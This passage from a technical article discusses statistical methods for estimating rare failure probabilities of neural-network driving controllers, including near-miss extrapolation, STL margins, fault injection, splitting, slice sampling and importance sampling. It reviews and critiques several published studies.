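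A tester of neural controllers can use the same data to check whether the network's near misses predicted its own crashes, and they did not. At the intersection with the most real crashes, the separate fits predicted 4.25 crashes a year, close to the 2.67 in the police records, but the simulated cars crashed 27 times in five simulated hours, a rate of 47,304 a year. At another intersection, the prediction was 0.24 a year, and the simulation had one crash in five hours. The other three intersections had no simulated crashes.

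Part of this gap may come from the calculation. The study's printed formula multiplies the chance that one near miss becomes a crash by the number of observation periods in a year, but not by the number of near misses in each period. Without that factor, the published curves roughly reproduce the pooled predictions. Including it would raise all the predictions and weaken the match with police records. The missing factor is unlikely to explain the gap with the simulated crashes, because that would take about 11,000 near misses per hour at one intersection.

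Liu and colleagues attribute the unrealistic crashes to the training data, which contain many near misses and hardly any crashes. If they are right, the network has learned how people get into and out of close encounters, but not what they do when one goes wrong. Any controller trained mainly on successful driving could have the same weakness. Its failures would then come from situations missing from its training data, unlike its near misses.

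### What carries over to STL margins

A threat measure can serve as one comparison in an STL formula. If b is the brake threat number, the requirement "always (1 − b ≥ 0)" has a margin of 1 minus the highest b in the run. The lessons about thresholds, low-speed encounters and invisible causes apply directly to such a margin, but the numbers don't, since the 45-fold saving comes from human drivers and rear-end collisions. Reaching b = 1 is also a different event from a collision, because the car may still avoid one by steering.

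Most STL formulas combine several requirements, so near misses for one requirement can hide the fact that another has none. A formula with a distance rule and a lane rule could have hundreds of near misses, all for distance, while every failure is a lane departure.

On real roads, the margins themselves can also be wrong, because testers often calculate them from the vehicle's own sensors. If the network never detects a cyclist, the log omits the cyclist, and a run that nearly hit one can get a large margin. Salah, Li and Wang (2026), in *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control*, warn that a perception system can do well on standard benchmarks and still produce trajectories too unstable for identifying conflicts, because objects disappear behind others or the system confuses one object with another. A simulator avoids this problem because it has the true positions of all objects.

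Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) review ten ways to reduce road testing for assisted and automated driving in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*. They call extreme value analysis very promising because it yields a quantified result and has needed much less driving than counting in comparable cases. But their rating for threats to validity ranges from negative to positive, because it depends on whether the theory's conditions hold for the particular system and measure, which they could not assess in general. They also find no guidelines for choosing the measure or doing the analysis. They think none of the ten approaches can fully replace road tests.

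Testers who simulate a grid of scenarios often assume that behaviour changes smoothly between neighbouring grid points. In their review, Betschinske and colleagues cite work showing that this assumption doesn't hold in general, and they know of no established way to ensure that it does.

### Checking an extrapolation

One way to check the fitted curve is to predict how often an event milder than failure will occur, then count those events in a second batch of runs, since the curve was fitted to the first. In the example with 200 near misses and a scale of 0.1 m, the curve predicts that 0.1% of runs will have a margin below 0.70 m. A second batch of 10,000 runs should contain about ten such runs, and any number from 5 to 16 would be unremarkable. A count of 40 would show that the curve is wrong.

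This check covers only the step from 2% of runs to 0.1%, a factor of 20, while the full extrapolation runs from 2% to a failure probability of 9.1e-7, a factor of about 22,000. The car with the hidden detection fault would pass as easily as the car without it, because the fault doesn't affect margins near 0.70 m.

Injecting faults tests more directly whether near misses and failures share causes. In a simulator, the tester can make the detector miss an object for one image, then two, then ten, and measure the margin each time. If the margin shrinks step by step, faults of this type produce near misses as well as failures. If it jumps from well above zero to negative, they don't produce near misses, and analyzing near misses won't reveal how common these faults are.

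Fault injection can also replace the extrapolation for a known fault. Betschinske and colleagues describe a decomposition from ISO 21448, an international standard for driving systems that are unsafe even when nothing has broken:

rate of failures = rate of the triggering event × probability of failure given the event.

Suppose engineers run only the detector on 100,000 independently recorded encounters, which takes much less computation than simulating full runs, and find 30 long misses. With 97.5% confidence, the rate of long misses is at most 4.3e-4 per encounter. They then inject such misses into 500 simulated runs, and two end in collisions. With 97.5% confidence, the probability of a collision after a long miss is at most 1.4%. Multiplying the two limits gives a limit of 6.2e-6 collisions per encounter from this cause, with at least 95% confidence. Supporting the same limit by counting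 collisions in full runs would take about 490,000 runs without a collision.

This calculation needs no assumption about the tail, but it does require that the recorded encounters come from the operating distribution and that the injected misses resemble real ones and occur in the same situations. If the detector mostly misses objects at night and the tester injects misses by day, the 1.4% is wrong. Betschinske and colleagues raise a similar concern about recordings from an older vehicle, which may not produce the same triggering events as the new one.

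A third check is to fit each type of failure separately, because the types may depend on different factors. *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR* (Anis, Zhou and Lord, 2025) used trajectories recorded by automated vehicles at 28 sites along a boulevard in Miami, and modelled near misses between vehicles separately from near misses with kerbs and medians. Between intersections, the extremes for pairs of vehicles depended on relative speed, distance and deceleration, whereas those involving kerbs and medians depended mainly on distance. At intersections, relative speed and distance mattered for pairs of vehicles, but no feature of the vehicles' motion had a statistically significant effect on near misses with kerbs and medians.

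The models also ranked risk better for pairs of vehicles than for kerbs and medians. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.89 between intersections and 0.82 at intersections for pairs of vehicles, compared with 0.79 and 0.75 for kerbs and medians. These scores measure only how well a model ranks cases by risk, so a model can score well even if all its probabilities are wrong by a factor of ten.

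With STL, separating the types of near miss takes almost no extra computation, because the algorithm already calculates the margin of every part of the formula to get the total. As with the log-concave bounds, the tester can treat each part separately and add the results, but each part then has less data. If 180 of 200 near misses concern distance and 20 concern the lane, the standard error of the shape parameter for an exponential tail is 0.07 for distance and 0.22 for the lane. The lane fit is then nearly useless for extrapolation, which the tester would not see from a single fit to all 200.

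Designers can also add requirements that expose hidden causes of failure. If a formula requires the network to detect every vehicle before it is closer than 40 m, a detection at 41 m counts as a near miss even when the car stops comfortably. *A Novel Approach for the Safety Validation of Emergency Intervention Functions* (Betschinske et al., 2024) applies extreme value estimation to emergency intervention systems, using a measure of how close the system came to intervening wrongly. This requires access to signals inside the software. Such measures move the extrapolation closer to the cause of the failure, but an object that the network doesn't recognise at any distance still produces no near misses.

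A controller can pass all these checks and still have a failure type that nobody has observed or thought to inject. Suppose the checks and the fit establish beyond doubt that visible failures have a probability of at most 1e-6. The total failure probability also includes hidden failures, for which 10,000 clean runs still support only the pass/fail bound of 3.0e-4. To lower that bound, engineers need other evidence, such as measured failure rates for individual components. Nilsson and colleagues see this as an advantage of automated vehicles over human drivers, since engineers know far more about what can go wrong in a machine and can test many of the causes separately.

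## Using margins to steer simulations towards failure

Tail fits and shape restrictions infer the failure probability from runs that passed. A tester with a simulator can also use margins just to choose which runs to repeat or vary, so that the simulator produces failures. The tester then estimates the failure probability from these failures, correcting for having searched for them, and needs no formula for the tail. But the tester must be able to restart a run or choose its disturbances, so this doesn't work with recorded road driving.

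### Splitting in stages

Suppose the failure probability is 1e-6. Choose margin thresholds so that one run in ten falls below the first, one in ten of those falls below the second, and so on, until the sixth threshold is zero. The failure probability is then a product of six factors:

p = P(margin < m₁) · P(margin < m₂, given margin < m₁) · … · P(margin < 0, given margin < m₅).

Each factor is 0.1, which takes few runs to estimate. Splitting does this without knowing the thresholds in advance:

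1. Simulate N runs from the operating distribution and compute their margins.
2. Set a threshold that a chosen share of the runs fall below, and discard the others.
3. Replace each discarded run with a new one that also falls below the threshold, usually by copying a surviving run and re-simulating or changing part of it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the threshold reaches zero, then multiply the surviving shares together.

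If the replacements were independent draws from the runs below each threshold, each stage of n runs would add 9/n to the squared relative error, for a total of 54/n over six stages. A relative error of 10% would then take about 5,400 runs per stage, or 32,400 in total, compared with 100 million for plain Monte Carlo.

*Moving Particles* (Walter, 2014) traces the idea to work on simulation in the mid-1950s. Structural reliability engineers call it subset simulation.

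### The ideal version and its exact interval

The most efficient version discards only the run with the highest margin at each step. Walter analyses this version under ideal conditions, where each replacement is drawn independently from the operating distribution restricted to lower margins.

For example, with N = 1, the tester simulates a run, replaces it with a random run that has a lower margin, and repeats this until a run fails. Let a run's position be −ln F(margin), where F(m) is the probability that a run's margin is at most m. If margins have a continuous distribution, F(margin) is uniform between 0 and 1, so the first run's position has an exponential distribution with mean 1. A run fails if its position exceeds −ln p, which is 13.8 for p = 1e-6.

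The exponential distribution is memoryless, so among runs beyond position t, the distance past t is also exponential with mean 1. Each replacement therefore moves the run forward by an independent exponential step, and the number of replacements before it fails has a Poisson distribution with mean −ln p. If one in a million random runs fails, a run reaches failure after fewer than 14 replacements on average.

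With N runs, the total number of replacements M has a Poisson distribution with mean −N ln p. The estimate

p̂ = (1 − 1/N)^M

is correct on average, and its relative error is √(p^(−1/N) − 1), or about √(−ln p / N).

| Failure probability | Starting runs N for 10% relative error | Total simulations | Plain Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e-3 | 694 | 5,500 | 100,000 |
| 1e-6 | 1,388 | 20,600 | 100 million |
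| 1e-9 | 2,083 | 45,200 | 100 billion |

Walter gives a confidence interval based on a normal approximation, but the Poisson distribution also gives an exact one. Fewer replacements mean failure was easier to reach, so an upper limit on p corresponds to a lower limit on the Poisson mean. If λ is the 95% lower limit on that mean given M, then p is at most e^(−λ/N) with 95% confidence. For example, 675 starting runs and 9,325 replacements use 10,000 simulations and give an upper limit of 1.3e-6, far below the pass/fail bound of 3.0e-4.

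Under the ideal conditions, this limit is a valid bound however few runs the tester starts with. The limit doesn't depend on the scale of the margin, because the procedure uses only the order of the runs. The derivation works for any continuous score that is negative exactly when the run fails. Distance margins and time margins would rank the runs differently but give the same Poisson distribution.

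### What the ideal conditions hide

The bound of 1.3e-6 is consistent with the earlier result that no procedure valid for every system can often support such a claim after 10,000 runs, because the count of 10,000 for this bound leaves out the work of finding the replacements.

Suppose the tester finds each replacement by simulating random runs until one has a lower margin than the current run. With N = 1, this is plain Monte Carlo that also records each new lowest margin. The tester records about 14 new lows before the first failure, but still needs a million runs on average to reach it. Splitting saves simulations only if the tester can generate low-margin runs with fewer simulations than random sampling takes.

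The methods that need less computation all start from a run with a low margin and look for worse runs nearby. They rely on a connection between near misses and failures, which the faulty twin lacks. Without an assumption that excludes the twin, the earlier limit for testers who choose their own conditions applies to every practical version of splitting.

Bachoc, Bachouch and Lenôtre (2014) call exact conditional sampling a "strong assumption" in *Hastings-Metropolis Algorithm on Markov Chains for Small-Probability Estimation*. The usual substitute is a Markov chain, a sequence of random steps that each depend only on the current position. The chain starts from a surviving run's list of disturbances w and proposes a slightly different list. If the new run's margin is still below the threshold, the chain may move to the new list. Otherwise it stays put. After enough steps, the result is nearly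 an independent draw from the runs below the threshold.

For standard normal disturbances, Walter proposes

w′ = (w + 0.3z) / √1.09,

where z is a fresh list of standard normal numbers. Dividing by √1.09 keeps the variance at 1, so the chain would sample from the operating distribution if it accepted every proposal. The margin is then the only thing to check.

Each check takes a simulation, so with Walter's 20 steps per replacement, the 1e-6 example needs about 385,000 simulations instead of 20,600, which is still 260 times fewer than plain Monte Carlo. The tester can run separate groups on different computers and add up their replacements. In Walter's examples, the replacement counts were consistent with a Poisson distribution even for small groups, though the paper recommends at least ten runs per group.

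Bachoc and colleagues extend the method to whole simulated paths whose length is random. They apply it to radiation shielding, where a neutron collides repeatedly until the shield absorbs it or it leaves the region of interest. A reactor vessel can reduce the flow of neutrons by a factor of about 10 trillion, so a neutron would almost never get through in a plain simulation. The researchers prove that their chain converges to the correct distribution as the number of steps grows. In their tests, the advantage over plain Monte Carlo increased as the probability fell. However, the proof doesn't establish how many steps a particular system needs, and the Poisson interval is exact only in the limit.

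### When the surviving runs miss a route to failure

A chain that takes small steps may never cross from one type of near miss to another. Suppose 20% of runs come close to another car, and one in 20,000 of those ends in a collision. Suppose also that 0.4% of runs drift towards the lane edge, and 1% of those leave the lane. Collisions then contribute 1e-5 to the failure probability and lane departures contribute 4e-5, for a total of 5e-5.

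With 250 starting runs, there is a 37% chance that none of them drifts. If none does, and small changes can't turn a close approach into a drift, splitting finds only the collisions and gives an estimate of about 1e-5, a fifth of the true value. The later stages don't reveal this error, and using more steps per replacement doesn't help. Using more starting runs does help. With 2,500, the chance that none drifts is less than one in 20,000.

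The score also matters much more here than in the ideal version, because it determines which runs survive. A distance margin can favour a slow approach where a time margin would favour a fast one. If most collisions involve fast approaches, copying the slow ones wastes simulations and may displace the useful runs. Åsljung's 2022 thesis at Chalmers University of Technology compares threat measures as the score that guides subset simulation. When an STL formula has several requirements, running splitting separately on each keeps common near misses for one requirement from displacing rare ones for another.

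### A lane change under four traffic rules

Innes and Ramamoorthy applied splitting to STL margins without a Markov chain over the disturbances. Their simulator draws new sensor noise at every step, so they can copy a run up to some moment and continue it with different noise.

In their scenario, a car starts in the centre lane at 20 m/s with a target speed of 30 m/s. A stationary obstacle 25 m ahead forces it to change lanes. A slow vehicle moves into the overtaking lane after 0.6 seconds, and another merges from the right after one second. Each run lasts four seconds and has 40 steps. The only randomness comes from a model they fitted to 65,500 real detection records to imitate a lidar-based neural network detector. One part of the model predicts whether the detector misses an obstacle, and the other predicts the position error if it doesn't.

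They took four rules from an existing formalisation of the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic. The car must keep a safe distance, with a short grace period after another vehicle cuts in. It must not brake unnecessarily, and it must not drive so slowly that it holds up traffic. It also must not drive faster than the traffic on its left, except in slow-moving traffic or when merging from an access ramp.

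Their algorithm starts with 250 runs and, at each stage, replaces the 25 with the highest margins. To make each replacement, it copies a surviving run up to the first moment when that run's margin so far falls below the threshold, then simulates the rest again. It stores intermediate results so it can update the margin at each step without going back over the whole run.

All four rules have the form "always", with conditions inside that depend only on the present and the past. The margin so far can therefore never rise as the run continues, so every copy is guaranteed to end below the threshold. An "eventually" requirement gives no such guarantee, because a car that has not yet reached its goal has a low margin that rises if the car gets there later.

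They compared splitting with plain Monte Carlo and two forms of importance sampling, one fixed and one learned. The fixed form used a detector that missed half of all obstacles and added large position errors to the rest. For the learned form, they trained a neural network over ten stages of 250 runs to produce the sensor errors found in the lowest-margin runs.

| Rule | Reference (100,000 runs) | Splitting | Plain Monte Carlo (250 runs) | Fixed importance sampling | Learned importance sampling |
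|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe distance | 9.1e-3 | 8.8e-3 | 1.2e-2 | 1.4e-8 | 7.1e-6 |
| No unnecessary braking | 2.0e-3 | 1.5e-3 | 0 | 2.8e-8 | 7.6e-22 |
| Preserve traffic flow | 3.6e-3 | 4.7e-3 | 0 | 2.0e-8 | 4.4e-18 |
| No faster than traffic on the left | 4.8e-5 | 3.5e-4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Splitting estimates were within about 30% of the reference values for three rules. For the rule with the rarest failures, the estimate was seven times too high, which is at least an error on the cautious side. The reference value for that rule is based on only about five failures, but even the upper end of its 95% interval, 1.2e-4, is a third of the splitting estimate.

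These estimates are averages over repetitions, and individual results varied widely. For the safe-distance rule, the published spread is 6.2e-3, or 70% of the estimate. It would be about 14% if the replacement runs were independent. Copied runs share their past, so 250 of them contain less information than 250 independent ones. For the rarest rule, the spread is 1.8e-3, more than twice the largest possible standard deviation of five non-negative numbers that average 3.5e-4. The table's caption gives five as the number of repetitions, so either the spread is not the standard deviation of five results or "repetitions" means something else there.

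The comparison with plain Monte Carlo also favours splitting, because plain Monte Carlo had only the 250 starting runs. Each splitting stage keeps 90% of its runs, so reaching a probability of 9.1e-3 takes about 45 stages and reaching 4.8e-5 takes about 94. At 25 replacements per stage, splitting needed roughly 1,100 to 2,400 further simulations, although most covered only part of a run. For the safe-distance rule, using the same number of full random runs would give a relative error of about 28%. If the published 70% is a standard deviation, plain Monte Carlo would have been more accurate. Innes and Ramamoorthy acknowledge that the varying number of simulations complicates comparisons, and plan to repeat them with equal amounts of computation.

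The advantage of splitting should grow as failures become rarer, but the algorithm can also stall, which was its main practical weakness in their tests of the rule with the rarest failures. They tried replacing between 2 and 225 of the 250 runs at each stage. When they replaced too few or too many, all the remaining runs often had exactly the same margin, so there were none below the threshold to copy. This kind of stall is called an extinction.

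Copying runs can also cause these ties, even if every predicate is graded rather than yes/no. Each copy includes the moment when the original run first fell below the threshold. If nothing worse happens in the re-simulated part, the margin at that moment becomes the copy's final margin, so several copies of the same run can tie. Such ties are common when 225 runs are replaced, because only 25 are left to copy from.

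Innes and Ramamoorthy note that the estimate converges to the true probability as the number of starting runs grows, but that the error has no guaranteed bound for a fixed number of starting runs. Their results therefore lack guaranteed coverage.

### Slice sampling for linear systems

For linear systems with normally distributed noise, a tester can generate low-margin runs without trial and error. Scher, Sadraddini and colleagues (2022) do this in *Elliptical Slice Sampling for Probabilistic Verification of Stochastic Systems*, using the fact that a whole run is one long normally distributed vector.

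Suppose x is a run on the desired side of the current threshold and y is a fresh random run, both measured as deviations from the average run. The combination

x cos θ + y sin θ

traces an ellipse as the angle θ goes from 0 to 360 degrees. Because cos²θ + sin²θ = 1, two independent random runs combined in this way have the same normal distribution at every angle. Along the ellipse, the margin can equal the threshold only where one of the formula's basic comparisons equals plus or minus the threshold. With linear comparisons, a simple formula gives all those angles. The algorithm sorts them, checks one point in each gap to see which arcs are allowed, and picks a random angle from those arcs. It never has to reject a run.

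The thresholds are set so that about half the runs pass each one, so a failure probability of 1e-6 requires about 20 levels. With K levels and n independent draws at each, the relative error is about √(K/n). An error of 10% therefore takes about 2,000 draws per level, or 40,000 in total, roughly twice as many as the ideal version needs. Scher and colleagues keep only every fourth draw to weaken the dependence between successive ones, which raises the total to 160,000. For a linear system, these draws take little computation because they require only matrix arithmetic.

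In one test, a robot had to avoid two obstacles and, whenever it entered one region, reach another within a quarter of a second. The method took 333 seconds on average, compared with 626 seconds for 10,000 plain Monte Carlo runs. Scher and colleagues give the failure probability as 0.027%, but 60% of their 100 batches of 10,000 Monte Carlo runs contained no failure. If the probability were 0.027%, only about 7% of the batches should have had none. The 60% figure suggests a true value of about 0.005%. In other tests with failure probabilities above 5%, plain Monte Carlo was faster.

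They also applied the method to a wheeled robot in a realistic simulator, where each run took 15 seconds. They fitted a normal distribution to a set of simulated trajectories and sampled from that distribution instead of the simulator. They stopped after 24 levels and concluded that the probability of hitting a tree is below about 6e-8. No simulated robot had to come near a tree to produce this figure, which is extrapolated from the fitted distribution and so has the weaknesses of the normal fit described earlier.

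In later work, Scher and colleagues derived an error bound for the linear case. If every level has a true probability of at least δ, then for any factor c above 1,

P(estimate ≥ c · p) ≤ exp(−2δ² (ln c)² n / K).

With δ = 0.5, ten levels and 250 draws per level, the estimate is at least double the true value with probability at most 0.25%. The bound limits only overestimates, not the underestimates that lead to unsafe claims. It also treats the draws as independent, and the tester has to assume or estimate δ.

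If the draws were independent and the thresholds fixed in advance, a tester could get the missing guarantee by computing an upper confidence limit on each level's probability and multiplying the limits. If 125 of 250 draws pass each of ten levels, the estimated failure probability is 9.8e-4. Multiplying ten 99.5% confidence limits gives an upper limit of about 4.5e-3, with at least 95% confidence overall. An actual slice sampler's draws are only approximately independent, so the guarantee would also be approximate.

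### Slice sampling for black-box systems

For nonlinear systems, Scher and colleagues draw the ellipse through the disturbances instead of the trajectories. There is then no formula for where the margin crosses the threshold, so each step needs several simulations. One version of their algorithm fits a Gaussian process to the margin along the ellipse. The other starts with a guess at the margin's Lipschitz constant, excludes angles too close to a tested run on the wrong side of the threshold, and raises the guess if that excludes the whole ellipse. Both versions assume that this constant is finite.

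The black-box version performed well on a synthetic problem with two separate failure regions, down to a known failure probability of 3.6e-6. Scher and colleagues chose more common failures for the realistic tests so that they could check the results with plain Monte Carlo.

| System | Random inputs | Slice sampling | Simulations | Plain Monte Carlo | Simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network driver with noisy lidar | 48,000 | 0.5% | 13,449 | 0.4% ± 0.05% | 13,449 |
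| Plane landing on a wire, uncertain starting point | 2 | 0.85% | 8,880 | 0.60% ± 0.08% | 8,880 |
| Same plane, noisy control surface | 67 | 0.026% | 18,189 | 0.13% ± 0.02% | 50,000 |

The first test used a neural network controller trained by reinforcement learning, in traffic with merging lanes. The estimates from steered simulations and plain Monte Carlo were close, which is encouraging for a problem with 48,000 random inputs. The sampled failures fell into three groups: collisions, runs that were too slow, and runs with both problems. But the test doesn't show that steering reduces the number of simulations needed, because plain Monte Carlo was already accurate with the same number.

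The last test is more worrying. Slice sampling estimated the failure probability at one-fifth of the Monte Carlo value, which is based on about 65 failures, too many for chance to explain the difference. This failure was the rarest of the three, and the error makes the plane look safer than it is. Scher and colleagues leave error bounds for nonlinear systems to future work and warn that the method may not work for chaotic systems or for failures that are too abrupt and sparse.

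### Importance sampling with a proposal learned from margins

Importance sampling draws the disturbances from a different distribution, called the proposal, under which failures are common. It weights each failure by its density under the operating distribution divided by its density under the proposal. The average of these weights, with passing runs counted as zero, estimates the failure probability. This estimate is correct on average as long as the proposal can produce every possible failure.

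A good proposal can save even more runs than splitting. Suppose a run fails when a single standard normal disturbance exceeds 4.75, which has probability 1e-6. If the tester draws the disturbance from a normal distribution centred on 4.75, half the runs fail, and about 540 runs give a relative error of 10%. This tester already knew where the failures were, but a tester with an unfamiliar system has to learn that from the margins.

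Steering simulations towards failure can make the estimated failure probability badly wrong. In the lane-change study, the learned importance sampler estimated a probability of 7.6e-22 for breaking the traffic-flow rule, when the true value was about 2.0e-3. Over its ten stages, failures became more frequent in the simulations while the estimated probability fell. Innes and Ramamoorthy conclude that the sampler had concentrated on a small set of very unlikely failures. For the rule with the rarest failures, the lowest margins stopped falling at about the sixth stage, and the sampler never found a failure.

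Weights can be this small in long runs because a run's weight is a product over all its steps. A proposal that is only moderately wrong at each step can therefore give the whole run a negligible weight. For example, if the sensor error at each of 40 steps is a third as likely under the operating distribution as under the proposal, the run's weight is 3^(−40), or about 8e-20.

Correct weights remove bias, but a campaign can still miss a group of failures. Suppose a system has failures of type A with probability 1e-6 and of type B with probability 9e-6. The proposal produces type A in half of all runs and type B in one run in 100,000. In a campaign of 10,000 runs, there is a 90% chance that type B never appears. The estimate is then 1.0e-6 with an apparent relative error of 1%, although the true value is 1e-5. In the other 10% of campaigns, even one type B failure raises the estimate to at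 least 9e-5. These high estimates balance the low ones on average, but most testers would confidently report a failure probability ten times too low.

A simple safeguard is to draw half the runs from the operating distribution, so that no importance weight can exceed 2. If all 5,000 of those runs pass, they also give a pass/fail bound of 6.0e-4, which remains valid regardless of which failures the proposal distribution missed.

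Khandait, Biswas and colleagues (2026) build a proposal more systematically in *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DIFFTILT)*. Exponential tilting multiplies a base density by e^(βS), where S is a score that should be higher for runs closer to failure and β sets the strength of the tilt. Among all distributions with a given average score, the tilted one is closest to the base in KL divergence. In the example with a single normal disturbance, using the disturbance as the score and setting β to 4.75 gives exactly the shifted proposal.

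DiffTilt's base is a diffusion model, a neural network that generates examples by gradually removing noise. It learns from pairs of conditions and trajectories. The score, fitted to the simulations so far, predicts how close each pair comes to failing. DiffTilt runs only the most promising candidates in the real simulator, so every failure it reports is genuine even if the diffusion model is inaccurate.

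Khandait and colleagues prove that tilting makes failures more common if failing runs tend to score higher than passing ones. If every failing run scores at least g higher than every passing run, the share of failures under the tilted distribution is at least

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p) · e^(−βg)).

For p = 1e-6, setting βg to 13.8 makes at least half the runs fail. But if we had a score that separated failures so cleanly, we could already recognise them. If the score is low for a type of failure nobody has seen, tilting makes that type rarer.

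DiffTilt is designed to find failures, and estimating their probability is harder. Weights calculated from the diffusion model's density would give the failure probability under the learned distribution, which matches the probability under the operating distribution only if the model is accurate where failures occur. Khandait and colleagues acknowledge that stronger tilting can amplify the model's errors in those high-scoring regions.

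Deep-PrAE, an importance sampling method that Arief, Huang and colleagues published in 2021, comes with a certificate that limits the chance of underestimating the failure probability by more than a chosen relative error. It trains a neural network to mark out a region that contains every failure, then finds the most likely points on the region's boundary and builds the proposal distribution around them. If the region is too large, the estimate tends to be too high, which is safe.

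The certificate requires a known operating distribution of a suitable form, such as a normal distribution or a mixture of normals, and a region that contains every failure. To guarantee such a region, Deep-PrAE assumes that failures are monotone, meaning that if a run fails, any run whose disturbances are at least as large in every coordinate also fails. Each passing run then rules out failures under all milder disturbances, much as a Lipschitz constant would let it rule out failures within a ball around it. This assumption may be reasonable for a beam under several loads, but it is hard to defend for a neural network that processes camera images, because changing more pixels can turn a missed pedestrian back into a detected one.
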